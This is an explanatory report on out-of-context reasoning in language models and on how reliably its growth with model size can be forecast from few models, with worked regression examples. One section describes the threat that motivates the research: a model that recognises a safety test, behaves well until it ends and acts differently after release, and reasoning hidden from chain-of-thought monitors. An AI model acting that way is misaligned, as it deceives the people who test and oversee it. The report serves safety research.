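# How far trends in out-of-context reasoning can be extrapolated from a few language models

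## What out-of-context reasoning is and why its growth is forecast

Out-of-context reasoning is a language model's ability to reach a conclusion from knowledge it learned in training, when neither the premises nor the reasoning steps appear in its context. The context is the user's prompt plus whatever the model has already written in reply. Several studies report that larger models are better at this than smaller ones, and some researchers want to use that pattern to predict what later models will be able to do.

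Two examples recur in the literature. The first comes from Evans (2026), *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a primer by one of the researchers who first defined the term. A model is asked who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If it writes that Swift was born in 1989, that Camilo José Cela won the prize in 1989, and that the answer is therefore Cela, its reasoning is written out in the context. If it immediately answers "Camilo José Cela", it reasoned out of context, unless it had memorised the answer. This is a two-hop question because answering it requires combining two stored facts. "When was Taylor Swift born?" requires only one, so it is a one-hop question.

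In the second example, from *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". The model could then say that the city was Paris, although no single training document revealed this. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. In their formal definition, a hidden fact *z* (City 50337 is Paris) generates training documents *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ, each of which carries a little evidence about *z*. The same *z* generates test questions *Q* of a different form, such as which country the city is in. A model can do well on *Q* only if it has inferred *z* from the documents, and none of the documents is in the prompt at test time.

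If the researchers had put the distances in the prompt, the model would have been reasoning from its context, which researchers call in-context learning. Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The premises may still come from memory, but a person or a monitoring program can check the steps because they are written down.

In the Taylor Swift case, Evans assumes that the unwritten steps happen in the forward pass, the single run through the network's layers that produces the next word or piece of a word. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) explains that because the layers run in a fixed order, the network has to look up the first fact (1989) in an earlier layer than the second (the prize for 1989). Otherwise it finds the year too late to use it. In the hidden city case, however, at least part of the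 inference probably happens during training, as the model finds a compact way to store thousands of distances. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view from much simpler material in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They trained models on relations such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, asked about *a* < *c*, and concluded that the core of the reasoning happens in training and not at the moment of answering.

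### Definitions differ

The term "out-of-context" comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Egor Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023). Their models answered questions about people under made-up aliases, and could work out who an alias stood for only from other training documents. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) adopted the term and defined out-of-context reasoning. Under their definition, a model reasons out of context if a training document *d* influences its output *M*(*x*) on a prompt *x*, and seeing how *d* and *x* are related takes real understanding of both. They concede that nearly everything a language model does meets this condition to some degree, and they do not rigorously define "real understanding".

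Later papers define the concept differently. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) defines it in terms of documents from fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a small, chosen set of documents) and prompts unlike those documents. A strict reading of this definition excludes the Taylor Swift question, because a model learns the relevant facts before any fine-tuning.

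Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, define out-of-context reasoning more broadly, as the ability to deduce implications by associating concepts, whether or not a causal link connects them. A model that learns that Raul lives in Paris may conclude that he speaks French, which is sensible. If the training documents also pair living in Paris with coding in Java for other people, the model may conclude that Raul codes in Java. Huang and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and recorded where each model ranked the expected answer among the candidates, with 0 for first place. The average rank was between 0 and 0.13 for the real association of cities with languages, and between 0.15 and 4.55 for invented associations. The models therefore learned both kinds, but learned the real one more easily. A rising score on a test of invented associations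 would indicate a rising tendency to hallucinate, so a forecaster who pooled it with scores on Nobel Prize questions would be averaging measures of two different things.

The tasks also vary widely. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a fuller edition of the primer, includes arithmetic with no written steps, and models that describe themselves as "risk-loving" after training on examples of risky financial choices that never mention risk. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) adds inference to the best explanation. After training on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-4o could name at least one of them from sample replies.

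From here on, this report uses "out-of-context reasoning" in the broad sense, which covers both standard examples. This breadth makes it even more necessary to say which task a trend describes.

### Models, sizes and training

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of its size. The largest model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family has 175 billion. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The model gets most of its factual knowledge from this stage. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good outputs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems,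 write code and act as helpful assistants.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It grows with both the parameter count and the amount of training text, so two models of the same size can differ greatly in compute. A trend plotted against size may therefore differ from one plotted against compute.

Experimenters use fine-tuning to teach a model a fact that no model could have seen before. Two runs on the same documents rarely produce exactly the same results, because each run starts from a random number, the seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples. Repeating a run with new seeds shows how much of a score is noise. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used 20 seeds in their main experiment, and Berglund and colleagues used three for their comparison of model sizes.

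A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer built with nearly the same design and data. Comparing models within a family therefore comes close to isolating the effect of size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used the Pythia family and found that larger models were better at favouring information from sources that had proved reliable. The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. But the test also depended on facts about famous people that only the larger models knew, so the comparison did not isolate size completely.

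Pythia is also open, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the trained values of its parameters). Closed models, such as GPT-4, are available only through their developer's service. To fine-tune a closed model, a researcher has to pay for a fine-tuning service, which trains the model on the researcher's data without revealing the weights or the full training method. Many developers of closed models also don't disclose the parameter count, which makes it difficult to plot scores against size.

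### Why researchers want a forecast

Berglund and colleagues wanted to anticipate the emergence of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested. They define a model as situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and knows that all this applies to itself. They illustrate the last condition with an amnesiac Brad Pitt, who can learn a good deal about Brad Pitt from a newspaper without suspecting that the story is about him.

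The danger they describe is that a model with harmful goals recognises a safety test, behaves well until it is over, and behaves differently after release, while its developers see only that it passed. Much of the information such a model would need is public, and the academic papers and code repositories that describe safety tests end up in training data. The test prompt does not cite these documents, so the model would have to recognise its situation and recall the relevant ones unprompted. If it did this in a written chain of thought, a human overseer could catch it. Passing the test in this way therefore requires out-of-context reasoning.

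Berglund and colleagues therefore proposed measuring out-of-context reasoning instead of situational awareness itself. They wanted a component that is easier to measure and changes smoothly with model size, so that tests on small, harmless models would give warning about large ones. Their first results were encouraging. When models had to behave like fictitious chatbots described only in their fine-tuning data, accuracy rose with size in both GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-1 family.

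It is debatable how much warning a forecast of out-of-context reasoning gives, because the ability is at best one ingredient of situational awareness. Berglund and colleagues call it "plausibly" necessary for situational awareness, and they accept that even a score near 100% on their tests would not show a dangerous form of situational awareness. They also suspect that the tests may understate what a model can do with knowledge from pretraining, because the fine-tuning set is small and uniform.

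Some reasons to forecast out-of-context reasoning do not depend on situational awareness. Treutlein and colleagues were concerned that censoring training data might not work. A developer may delete a hazardous fact, such as how to make a pathogen, but a model may reconstruct it from the hints that remain. Balesni and colleagues were concerned with oversight. If models could not combine even two facts without writing the first one down, they would have to work out any complicated plan in their chain of thought, and reading it would be a strong safeguard.

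That second concern has become more pressing in 2026. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss. OpenAI has published this loss for 13 of its models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. If the link between perplexity and reasoning without a chain of thought holds, this ability may now be growing faster than any trend from older models would suggest.

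At least one public forecast in this area has already failed. In January 2023, Leo Gao hypothesised that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. His test, posted on the prediction site Manifold, was whether by 2026 a model could give the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were each asked this question 128 times and answered correctly every time.

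### Two ways of measuring it

Researchers either teach a model new facts by fine-tuning and test what it does with them, or question it about facts it already holds.

Experimenters can control which facts a model has seen by teaching it new ones. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and the open Llama 3 8B, on facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. No pretraining document contains the answer to "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so a correct immediate answer has to come from combining the two facts. All four models recalled the single facts and did well on such two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but they scored at chance when they could not. Forcing Llama 3 to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second did not help.

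The same study found that models can often combine two separately learned facts without writing out intermediate steps when one of the facts comes from pretraining. For example, a model that learns in fine-tuning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python can often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. Models also succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. The failure therefore seems to result at least partly from the artificial way the models learned the facts.

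Testing a model on facts it has already learned avoids this artificiality and needs no fine-tuning, but the model may answer through shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If her name and "United States" often occur together in the training data, a model can answer correctly without reasoning about years. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training, but this is hard to check when only the developer can search the data.

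Greenblatt tried to make shortcuts unlikely by chaining unrelated facts, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", and by choosing questions with so many possible answers that guessing the most common one would score under 5%. On two-hop questions, GPT-4 got 9.7% right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. The rise is steep but not uniform, since Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also depend on adding meaningless filler numbers after the question, without which Gemini 3 Pro scored 46%. Because Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, Greenblatt counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong, but acknowledges a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

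The two methods can thus give opposite impressions of the same ability. A model may score at chance on planted facts even though it has the ability, or score well on familiar facts without using it. Balesni and colleagues warn about both errors and add that it remains unclear how two-hop reasoning without written steps changes with model size. A forecaster has to estimate this relationship from a modest number of models, tested on different tasks under conditions that the experimenters only partly controlled.

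## Define the forecast and count the models behind it

The claim that out-of-context reasoning grows with scale is too vague to score until a forecaster fixes the task, the metric, the measure of scale, the target model and the threshold. For example, the only LLaMA-1 models that Berglund and colleagues tested in their experiment with fictitious chatbots were those with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A forecaster could ask whether LLaMA-1 65B would average more than 35% over the seven chatbots in the one-hop version of that experiment, with the same documents, prompt and grading. The 65B model already exists, so a researcher with the weights and enough hardware could settle the question.

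A forecast has to name the tasks it averages over and say what counts as success, because small changes in the wording of either would change the answer. The largest GPT-3 model scored 100% on one chatbot's task, repeating a fixed sentence, and 0% on another's, answering in German. When Berglund and colleagues only asked models to recall what a chatbot does, even the smallest reached the best possible score given enough data, so there was no improvement with size left to forecast. The small models did much worse when they had to act on the description.

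Measuring scale by parameter count involves some guesswork for GPT-3. OpenAI offered the four models as ada, babbage, curie and davinci, and *Inferring Implicit Relations in Complex Questions with Language Models* (2022) gives their estimated sizes as 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The paper also compares davinci with text-davinci, a later model of the same size that OpenAI trained differently. When the models had to name the unstated relations that a question depends on, the share they found rose from 0.43 with davinci to 0.52 with text-davinci, a gain that size does not explain.

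Depth may matter separately from size, since a model can combine two facts only if it looks up the first in an earlier layer than the second. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that adding layers to a small network closed the gap between immediate answers and answers with a chain of thought, while adding attention heads, the parts of a layer that relate one piece of the input to another, did not. The test problems were logic puzzles rather than questions about remembered facts, so this is only a hint about out-of-context reasoning. In the usual model families, larger models also have more layers. The Llama models in *Hopping Too Late* (2024), a study of how models process two-hop questions, have 32 layers at 7 and 8 billion parameters, 40 at 13 billion and 80 at 70 billion. A trend across such models cannot separate the effect of depth from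 that of size.

The target model should have a known size and preferably belong to the same family as the models that supplied the trend. The threshold has to be well above what a model without the ability would score, and the chatbot experiment shows how to find that score.

### The chatbot experiment

Berglund and colleagues invented ten chatbots and tested models on seven of them. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective. Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Kakapo picks out the name in a text, and Narwhal judges whether a text is positive or negative. Quokka replies to everything with the same sentence about being helpful, harmless and honest. The fine-tuning documents described these seven chatbots but included no examples of their replies. For each of the other three, the documents also included 50 demonstrations,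 so that a model could learn that a chatbot's description predicts its behaviour.

Each description appeared in 300 wordings, nearly all written by ChatGPT. The fine-tuning set therefore had 300 × 10 + 50 × 3 = 3,150 documents, and each model trained on it once. The test prompt named a chatbot and gave it an input such as "What's the weather like?" without mentioning its task. Each chatbot had 100 test questions. Simple programs graded most answers by looking for the right word, a language detector checked Pangolin's German, and ChatGPT judged whether Albatross's answers were wrong. The overall score is the average over the seven chatbots. The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3 and two of LLaMA-1, each with three seeds.

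On the standard prompt, the GPT-3 models scored 10%, 14%, 29% and 37%, from smallest to largest. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 2% before fine-tuning. For LLaMA-1, the average of the published per-task scores is 22% at 7 billion parameters and 23% at 13 billion (own calculation). On this prompt, scores clearly improve with size only in GPT-3.

The two-hop version was much harder. The prompt replaced the chatbot's name with an alias, such as "Latent's AI assistant", and 200 extra documents per chatbot linked its name to its aliases. No document containing an alias mentioned the task, so a model had to combine "Latent released Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German". LLaMA-1 13B scored highest, at 9%.

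An average of 9% is not far above the noise. In a preliminary one-hop trial without rewordings, GPT-3 175B had scored up to 6%, and the researchers attributed the difference from 2% to errors in the automatic grading of one task. A model would also average 9% if it succeeded on about 60% of the inputs for one of seven tasks and failed at everything else. The better evidence for two-hop reasoning comes from a single case. With one particular prompt, GPT-3 models answered most of Pangolin's questions in German, which is hard to explain unless they had combined the two facts. This suggests that the ability exists, but provides very little basis for estimating how it grows.

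Even in the one-hop version, some of the growth may not come from better out-of-context reasoning. A small model may be unable to give Zimbabwe's calling code, whatever it has learned about Aardvark. To test this, Berglund and colleagues asked the base models the same questions in a prompt that gave worked examples of unrelated tasks, then the task description. Accuracy again rose with model size, and was always higher than when the models had to recall the description from training. This gap was wider for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model than for the 6.7-billion-parameter one. Part of the rise in out-of-context scores therefore reflects larger models being better at the tasks themselves.

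The ratio between the two scores followed no consistent pattern, so a forecaster cannot isolate the out-of-context part by dividing one by the other. The score with instructions in the prompt is still useful as a practical ceiling, because a threshold above it would require a model to do better from memory than with the instructions in front of it.

### Two-hop questions about facts the models already know

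Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, did no fine-tuning. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", and looked inside LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They measured each hop separately rather than marking answers right or wrong.

In the first hop, the model has to get from "the singer of 'Superstition'" to Stevie Wonder. The researchers took the model's internal state at the end of that phrase and calculated how probable it made the first piece of the name "Stevie Wonder". They then repeated the calculation with another song, such as "Thriller". The first hop counted as a success if the name was more probable with the right song, which would happen half the time by chance. At the best layer, the success rate was 71% for the 7-billion-parameter model,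 72% for the 13-billion and 78% for the 70-billion. When the researchers changed the relation instead of the song, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", the rates were 63%, 64% and 76%.

In the second hop, the model has to get from Stevie Wonder to his mother. The researchers worked out whether a slight push of the internal state towards "Stevie Wonder" would bring the model's predictions closer to those it made for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The answer was yes in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases, where chance is again 50%, so the second hop did not improve with size.

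By chance, a model would succeed at both hops 25% of the time. The success rate did not increase with model size when the researchers swapped the song, but when they swapped the relation, it rose from 38% for the smallest model to 43% for the largest. The same three models therefore support either a rising trend or a flat one, depending on the metric.

Yang and colleagues suggested that the flat second-hop trend might indicate a fundamental limitation of current architectures or pretraining. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* later reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered even three-hop questions correctly 34% of the time, which makes a hard limit look unlikely. However, that result does not extend the LLaMA-2 trend, because the questions and the metric are different.

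The forecast should state the rule for choosing questions as well as the task. Larger models generally memorise more, so a rising score might reflect better memory for ready-made answers, with no improvement in combining facts, if the questions aren't filtered to exclude such shortcuts as they are in the later paper by Yang, Kassner and colleagues.

### Size sweeps from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies include more sizes, though of much smaller models. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has the largest sweep. It lists 13 sizes, from 0.3 million to 1.34 billion parameters, with every model trained from scratch. The models trained on facts from a knowledge graph, a collection of triples such as (DC, is the capital of, USA). The real-world graph had 310,116 triples about 14,505 entities. The models were tested on completing missing triples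 by choosing among ten options. For instance, if A is B's father and B is C's father, a model should be able to infer that A is C's grandfather.

Bigger was not always better. After long training, the loss on unseen triples fell as models grew, reached a minimum and then rose again, although the loss on the training triples kept falling. The largest models were overfitting, which means that they matched the training facts so closely that they did worse on new ones. Wang and colleagues therefore looked at each model's best point during training, and defined the optimal size for a graph *G* as

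*N*\*(*G*) is the smallest number of parameters at which some model comes within *ε* of the lowest test loss achievable at any size.

Larger models could match this loss, but they had no need of the extra parameters. The optimal size depended on how complicated the graph was, which Wang and colleagues measured with a quantity they call graph search entropy:

*H*(*G*) = *N*ₑ (log *λ* + *H*ʳ)

Here *N*ₑ is the number of entities, *λ* is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which entities are connected, and *H*ʳ is the average uncertainty about which type of relation a random walk through the graph will follow next. Across the artificial graphs, the optimal model size rose roughly linearly with *H*, by about 124 parameters per bit. The line accounted for 85% of the variation and came close to the optimal size for the one real graph tested.

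Wang and colleagues say that the rise at large sizes comes from extreme training and that large models did much better with fewer steps, so the result doesn't predict that frontier models will get worse as they grow. The trend was also noisier when they wrote the facts as English sentences instead of random numbers. It matters more to a forecaster that someone who tested only three of the 13 sizes could have found a rise, a fall or a plateau, depending on which three.

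Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found no effect of model size. They pretrained GPT-2 models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. Some of these people also appeared in pretraining texts that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. For people who never appeared in such texts, models of every size answered 93% to 94% of one-hop questions correctly, but only 1% of two-hop questions.

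In the smallest model, two-hop accuracy reached 76% for people who had appeared in pretraining texts that combined facts, even when fine-tuning had included no questions about them. It stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the low accuracy comes from a lack of exposure to such texts and that adding parameters would not fix it. They cite earlier evidence that models of up to 175 billion parameters still combine learned facts unreliably.

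The argument is plausible for their artificial people, but three scores of 1% are weak evidence about larger models. Exact-match accuracy cannot show whether some models are closer to success than others when all of them score near zero. A model with 774 million parameters is also small, falling between the two smallest GPT-3 models in the chatbot experiment.

### How many sizes each study compares

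The table counts the distinct sizes in each family. It covers the main studies discussed so far and is not a complete survey.

| Study | What the models had to do | Models | Distinct sizes per family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues | Act as chatbots described in fine-tuning | GPT-3 (about 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B, 175B); LLaMA-1 (7B, 13B) | 4 and 2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Process two-hop prompts about known facts | LLaMA-2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | 3 |
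| *Hopping Too Late* | Process two-hop questions about known facts | LLaMA 2 (7B, 13B); LLaMA 3 (8B, 70B); Pythia (6.9B, 12B) | 2 in each |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Infer a hidden fact from many documents | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Sizes undisclosed |
| Balesni and colleagues | Combine invented facts from fine-tuning | Llama 3 (8B); Qwen 2.5 (7B); GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 1 in each open family; closed sizes undisclosed |
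| *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* | Answer two-hop and three-hop questions about known facts | Closed models such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro | Sizes undisclosed |
| Wang and colleagues | Complete missing triples in a knowledge graph | Llama-style models trained from scratch (0.3M to 1.34B) | 13 |
| Karmim and colleagues | Combine facts about invented people | GPT-2 trained from scratch (124M, 354M, 774M) | 3 |

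No model family in the table that a company released for general use has more than four known sizes. The studies that control training most carefully use models far smaller than those people want to forecast.

### Why the sample size is the number of models

With 700 questions and three seeds, each GPT-3 model in the chatbot experiment answered 2,100 times. That sounds like a lot of data, but a claim about size compares models, and there were four of them. A simple equation shows why the other numbers cannot make up for this. Write the measured score of model *i*, which has *N*ᵢ parameters, as

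*y*ᵢ = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *N*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

The slope *b* is the gain for each tenfold increase in model size. Measurement noise, *e*ᵢ, depends on the choice of questions and on random variation between fine-tuning runs. The term *u*ᵢ is how much better or worse the model is than its size would suggest, for reasons such as a quirk of its pretraining. More questions and more seeds reduce *e*ᵢ but not *u*ᵢ, because every seed starts from the same pretrained model.

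Suppose, for illustration, that *u*ᵢ typically shifts a score by 5 percentage points, the choice of questions by 2 points, and a single fine-tuning run by 3 points. With three seeds, the typical total error is √(5² + 2² + 3²/3), or about 5.7 points. With a hundred times as many questions and seeds, it is still 5.0 points. More questions and seeds can't reduce the error below the typical size of *u*ᵢ, which can only be averaged out by testing more models.

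The published studies also have many measurements but few models. Yang and colleagues used 45,595 prompts, so a success rate of about 70% has a sampling error of only 0.2 percentage points if the prompts are independent (own calculation), but their trend is based on three models. In a separate experiment on whether a model would exploit a flaw in its reward, Berglund and colleagues ran 50 combinations of seeds, all on LLaMA-1 7B. These runs made the result for that model very reliable but provide no evidence of how it changes with model size.

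When there are only a few models, scores can rise with size at every step by chance. If scores are unrelated to size and there are no ties, all *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 orderings of *n* models are equally likely, and the score rises at every step in only one of them.

| Models in the family | Possible orderings | Chance that unrelated scores rise in order of size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 2 (50%) |
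| 3 | 6 | 1 in 6 (17%) |
| 4 | 24 | 1 in 24 (4%) |

Comparing two models, such as GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 or LLaMA-1 7B with 13B, is therefore no better than a coin toss as evidence of a trend, however large the gap between their scores. It takes at least four models for the probability of a perfect ordering arising by chance to fall below the conventional 5% threshold, and the GPT-3 result just meets that standard.

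The chance of a trend appearing by luck is higher if researchers examine several measures and accept a trend in any of them. Yang and colleagues compared their three models on five measures: two for the first hop, one for the second hop, and two for both hops together. If the five measures were independent, the probability that at least one would rise in order by luck would be 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60% (own calculation). The measures overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is probably well above the 17% for a single measure. A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing the measure before looking at the scores.

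An ordering also leaves out how much the scores rise. GPT-3 gained 15 points when its size grew fivefold, from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters, but only 8 points when it grew another 26-fold.

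## Fit the trend and compute how uncertain it is

The four GPT-3 scores from the chatbot experiment are enough for a worked example of a forecast. The example estimates what a model ten or a hundred times the size of the largest one would have scored on the same seven tasks if OpenAI had built it the same way. The regression results below are this report's own calculations from the scores that Berglund and colleagues published for their default prompt.

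### The line

The largest model has 500 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it makes sense to work with logarithms. Let *x* be log₁₀ of the parameter count in billions, so that adding 1 to *x* means a tenfold increase in size, and let *y* be the score. Ordinary least squares chooses the line *y* = *a* + *bx* that makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. The solution is

*b* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / *S*ₓₓ, where *S*ₓₓ = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

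*a* = *ȳ* − *b x̄*

Here *x̄* = 0.682 and *ȳ* = 0.225 are the averages over the four models, and *S*ₓₓ = 4.075 measures how widely the sizes are spread. The slope is 0.4262 / 4.075 = 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The intercept is 0.154, the line's score for a model with 1 billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | *x* | Score | Value on the line | Miss (points) |
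|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.35 | −0.456 | 10% | 10.6% | −0.6 |
| babbage | 1.3 | 0.114 | 14% | 16.6% | −2.6 |
| curie | 6.7 | 0.826 | 29% | 24.0% | +5.0 |
| davinci | 175 | 2.243 | 37% | 38.8% | −1.8 |

The sizes are estimates, but this hardly affects the slope. Putting ada at 0.4 billion parameters changes it from 0.105 to 0.106.

The line accounts for 93% of the variation in scores (*R*² = 1 − 0.0035/0.0481 = 0.93, where 0.0035 is the sum of the squared misses and 0.0481 is the total variation). On a chart, this looks like a strong trend.

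### How well four models pin down the slope

The typical distance of a model from the line is

*s* = √(Σ(miss)² / (*n* − 2)) = √(0.0035/2) = 0.042

or 4.2 points. The divisor is *n* − 2 because a line can always pass exactly through two points, which leaves only two of the four scores to show how much models scatter around it. Statisticians say that the fit has two degrees of freedom. The standard error of the slope is *s*/√*S*ₓₓ = 0.042/2.02 = 0.021.

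With a large sample, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. With two degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 4.30, according to the *t* distribution table from the US standards agency, NIST (2015). The multiplier is larger because *s* is itself a very rough estimate. If the misses follow a normal distribution and four data points give *s* = 4.2, the 95% interval for the true scatter runs from 2 to 26 points.

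The 95% interval for the slope is therefore 0.105 ± 4.30 × 0.021, or 0.015 to 0.194. Using the multiplier of 1.96, which is not justified here, would have given an interval of 0.064 to 0.145, less than half as wide.

The interval excludes zero (*p* = 0.037), which is reasonable evidence that scores rose with size on this test. It is poor evidence about how fast they rose, since the top of the interval is about 13 times the bottom. If scores rise by 1.5 points per tenfold increase in size, a model a thousand times larger would gain only about 4.5 points, but if they rise by 19 points, the same model would be close to a perfect score.

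### The forecast

For a new model at *x*ₕ, the formula in Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* gives

*ŷ* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x*ₕ − *x̄*)²/*S*ₓₓ)

where *ŷ* = *a* + *bx*ₕ is the value on the line. The 1 under the root allows for the new model's own deviation from the trend. The 1/*n* allows for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. Only the last term depends on the new model's size, and it grows with the square of the distance from the average *x*.

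For a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as davinci, *x*ₕ = 3.243 and the line predicts 49%. The sum under the root is 1 + 0.25 + 1.61 = 2.86, so the standard error of the prediction is 4.2 × √2.86 = 7.1 points. Multiplying by 4.30 gives a margin of 30.5 points on either side, so the 95% prediction interval is 19% to 80%.

| | Ten times davinci | A hundred times davinci |
|---|---|---|
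| Value on the line | 49% | 60% |
| 95% interval for the line itself | 25% to 74% | 27% to 93% |
| 95% prediction interval for one new model | 19% to 80% | 22% to 97% |
| The same with the wrong multiplier, 1.96 | 35% to 63% | 43% to 77% |

The second row leaves out the 1 under the root, so it gives the range for the average score of many models of that size. Forecasting a single model's score requires the wider range in the third row, but some published intervals use the narrower one in the second.

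A 95% interval is a demanding standard. With the multipliers for lower confidence levels, the model ten times larger than davinci would score between 29% and 70% with 90% probability, and between 40% and 59% with 68% probability. There is about an 11% chance that it would score below davinci's 37%.

These probabilities depend on assumptions that four points cannot test. According to Penn State, the formula requires a linear relationship, independent and normal errors with equal variance, and a new *x* within the scope of the model. Extrapolation breaks the last condition by definition. The interval of 19% to 80% therefore assumes that the straight line continues, and leaves out the uncertainty about whether it does.

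### A high *R*² and small error bars

An *R*² of 0.93 is much less impressive with four models than with forty, because a line can fit so few points closely by chance. If scores were unrelated to size and varied randomly around one average, following a normal distribution, sets of four models would still give an *R*² of one third on average, and about one set in ten would exceed 0.8. With two models, *R*² is 1 unless their scores are equal.

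*R*² also describes only the sizes already tested. It contains no information about whether the relationship holds at 1.75 trillion parameters.

The error bars on the published chart leave out *u*ᵢ, each model's own deviation from the trend, because Berglund and colleagues calculated them from repeated fine-tuning runs on the same training and test sets. If every run of a given model had returned that model's average score, the error bars would have shrunk to zero, but the regression would have used the same four averages and the prediction interval would still have been 19% to 80%.

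### One model carries most of the trend

The four sizes are unevenly spaced. Davinci is 26 times larger than curie, whereas each of the other steps is a factor of four or five. A point far from the average *x* has more power to tilt the line, as a person at the end of a seesaw does, and statisticians measure this power as leverage. The formula in lecture notes from UC Irvine is

*h*ᵢ = 1/*n* + (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²/*S*ₓₓ

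The leverages of ada, babbage, curie and davinci are 0.57, 0.33, 0.26 and 0.85. For a straight-line fit, leverages always add up to 2 and none can exceed 1. The line must pass exactly through a point with a leverage of 1, and davinci's leverage is close to that.

The usual rule of thumb for flagging high leverage doesn't work with only four points. UC Irvine counts a leverage above 4/*n* as high and one above 6/*n* as extreme, so in its example with 21 points, a leverage of 0.36 is extreme. With four points, the thresholds are 1 and 1.5, which no point can exceed.

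A high-leverage point does no harm if its score is right. Penn State's *Influential Points* distinguishes points that could distort a regression from those that do, and advises investigating which kind a point is. That is difficult with davinci because there is no other GPT-3 model of similar size to compare it with. Davinci lies only 1.8 points from the line, but largely because it pulled the line towards itself, so a fairer check is to predict its score from the three smaller models alone.

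If davinci's score were 10 points higher, the slope would rise by 3.8 points per tenfold increase, more than a third of its current value. A 10-point error is quite possible, because changing the prompt can move the score that much.

*Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), gives the corresponding formula for the forecast. A prediction from a fitted line is a weighted sum of the observed scores, and the weight of model *i* is

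*w*ᵢ = 1/*n* + (*x*ₕ − *x̄*)(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)/*S*ₓₓ

For a GPT-3 model ten times larger than davinci, the weights are −0.47, −0.11, 0.34 and 1.23, from smallest to largest model. An error of 10 points in davinci's score becomes an error of 12 points in the forecast. At a hundred times davinci's size, the same error becomes 16 points. The weights on the two smallest models are negative because a higher score for either one would make the line flatter and the forecast lower.

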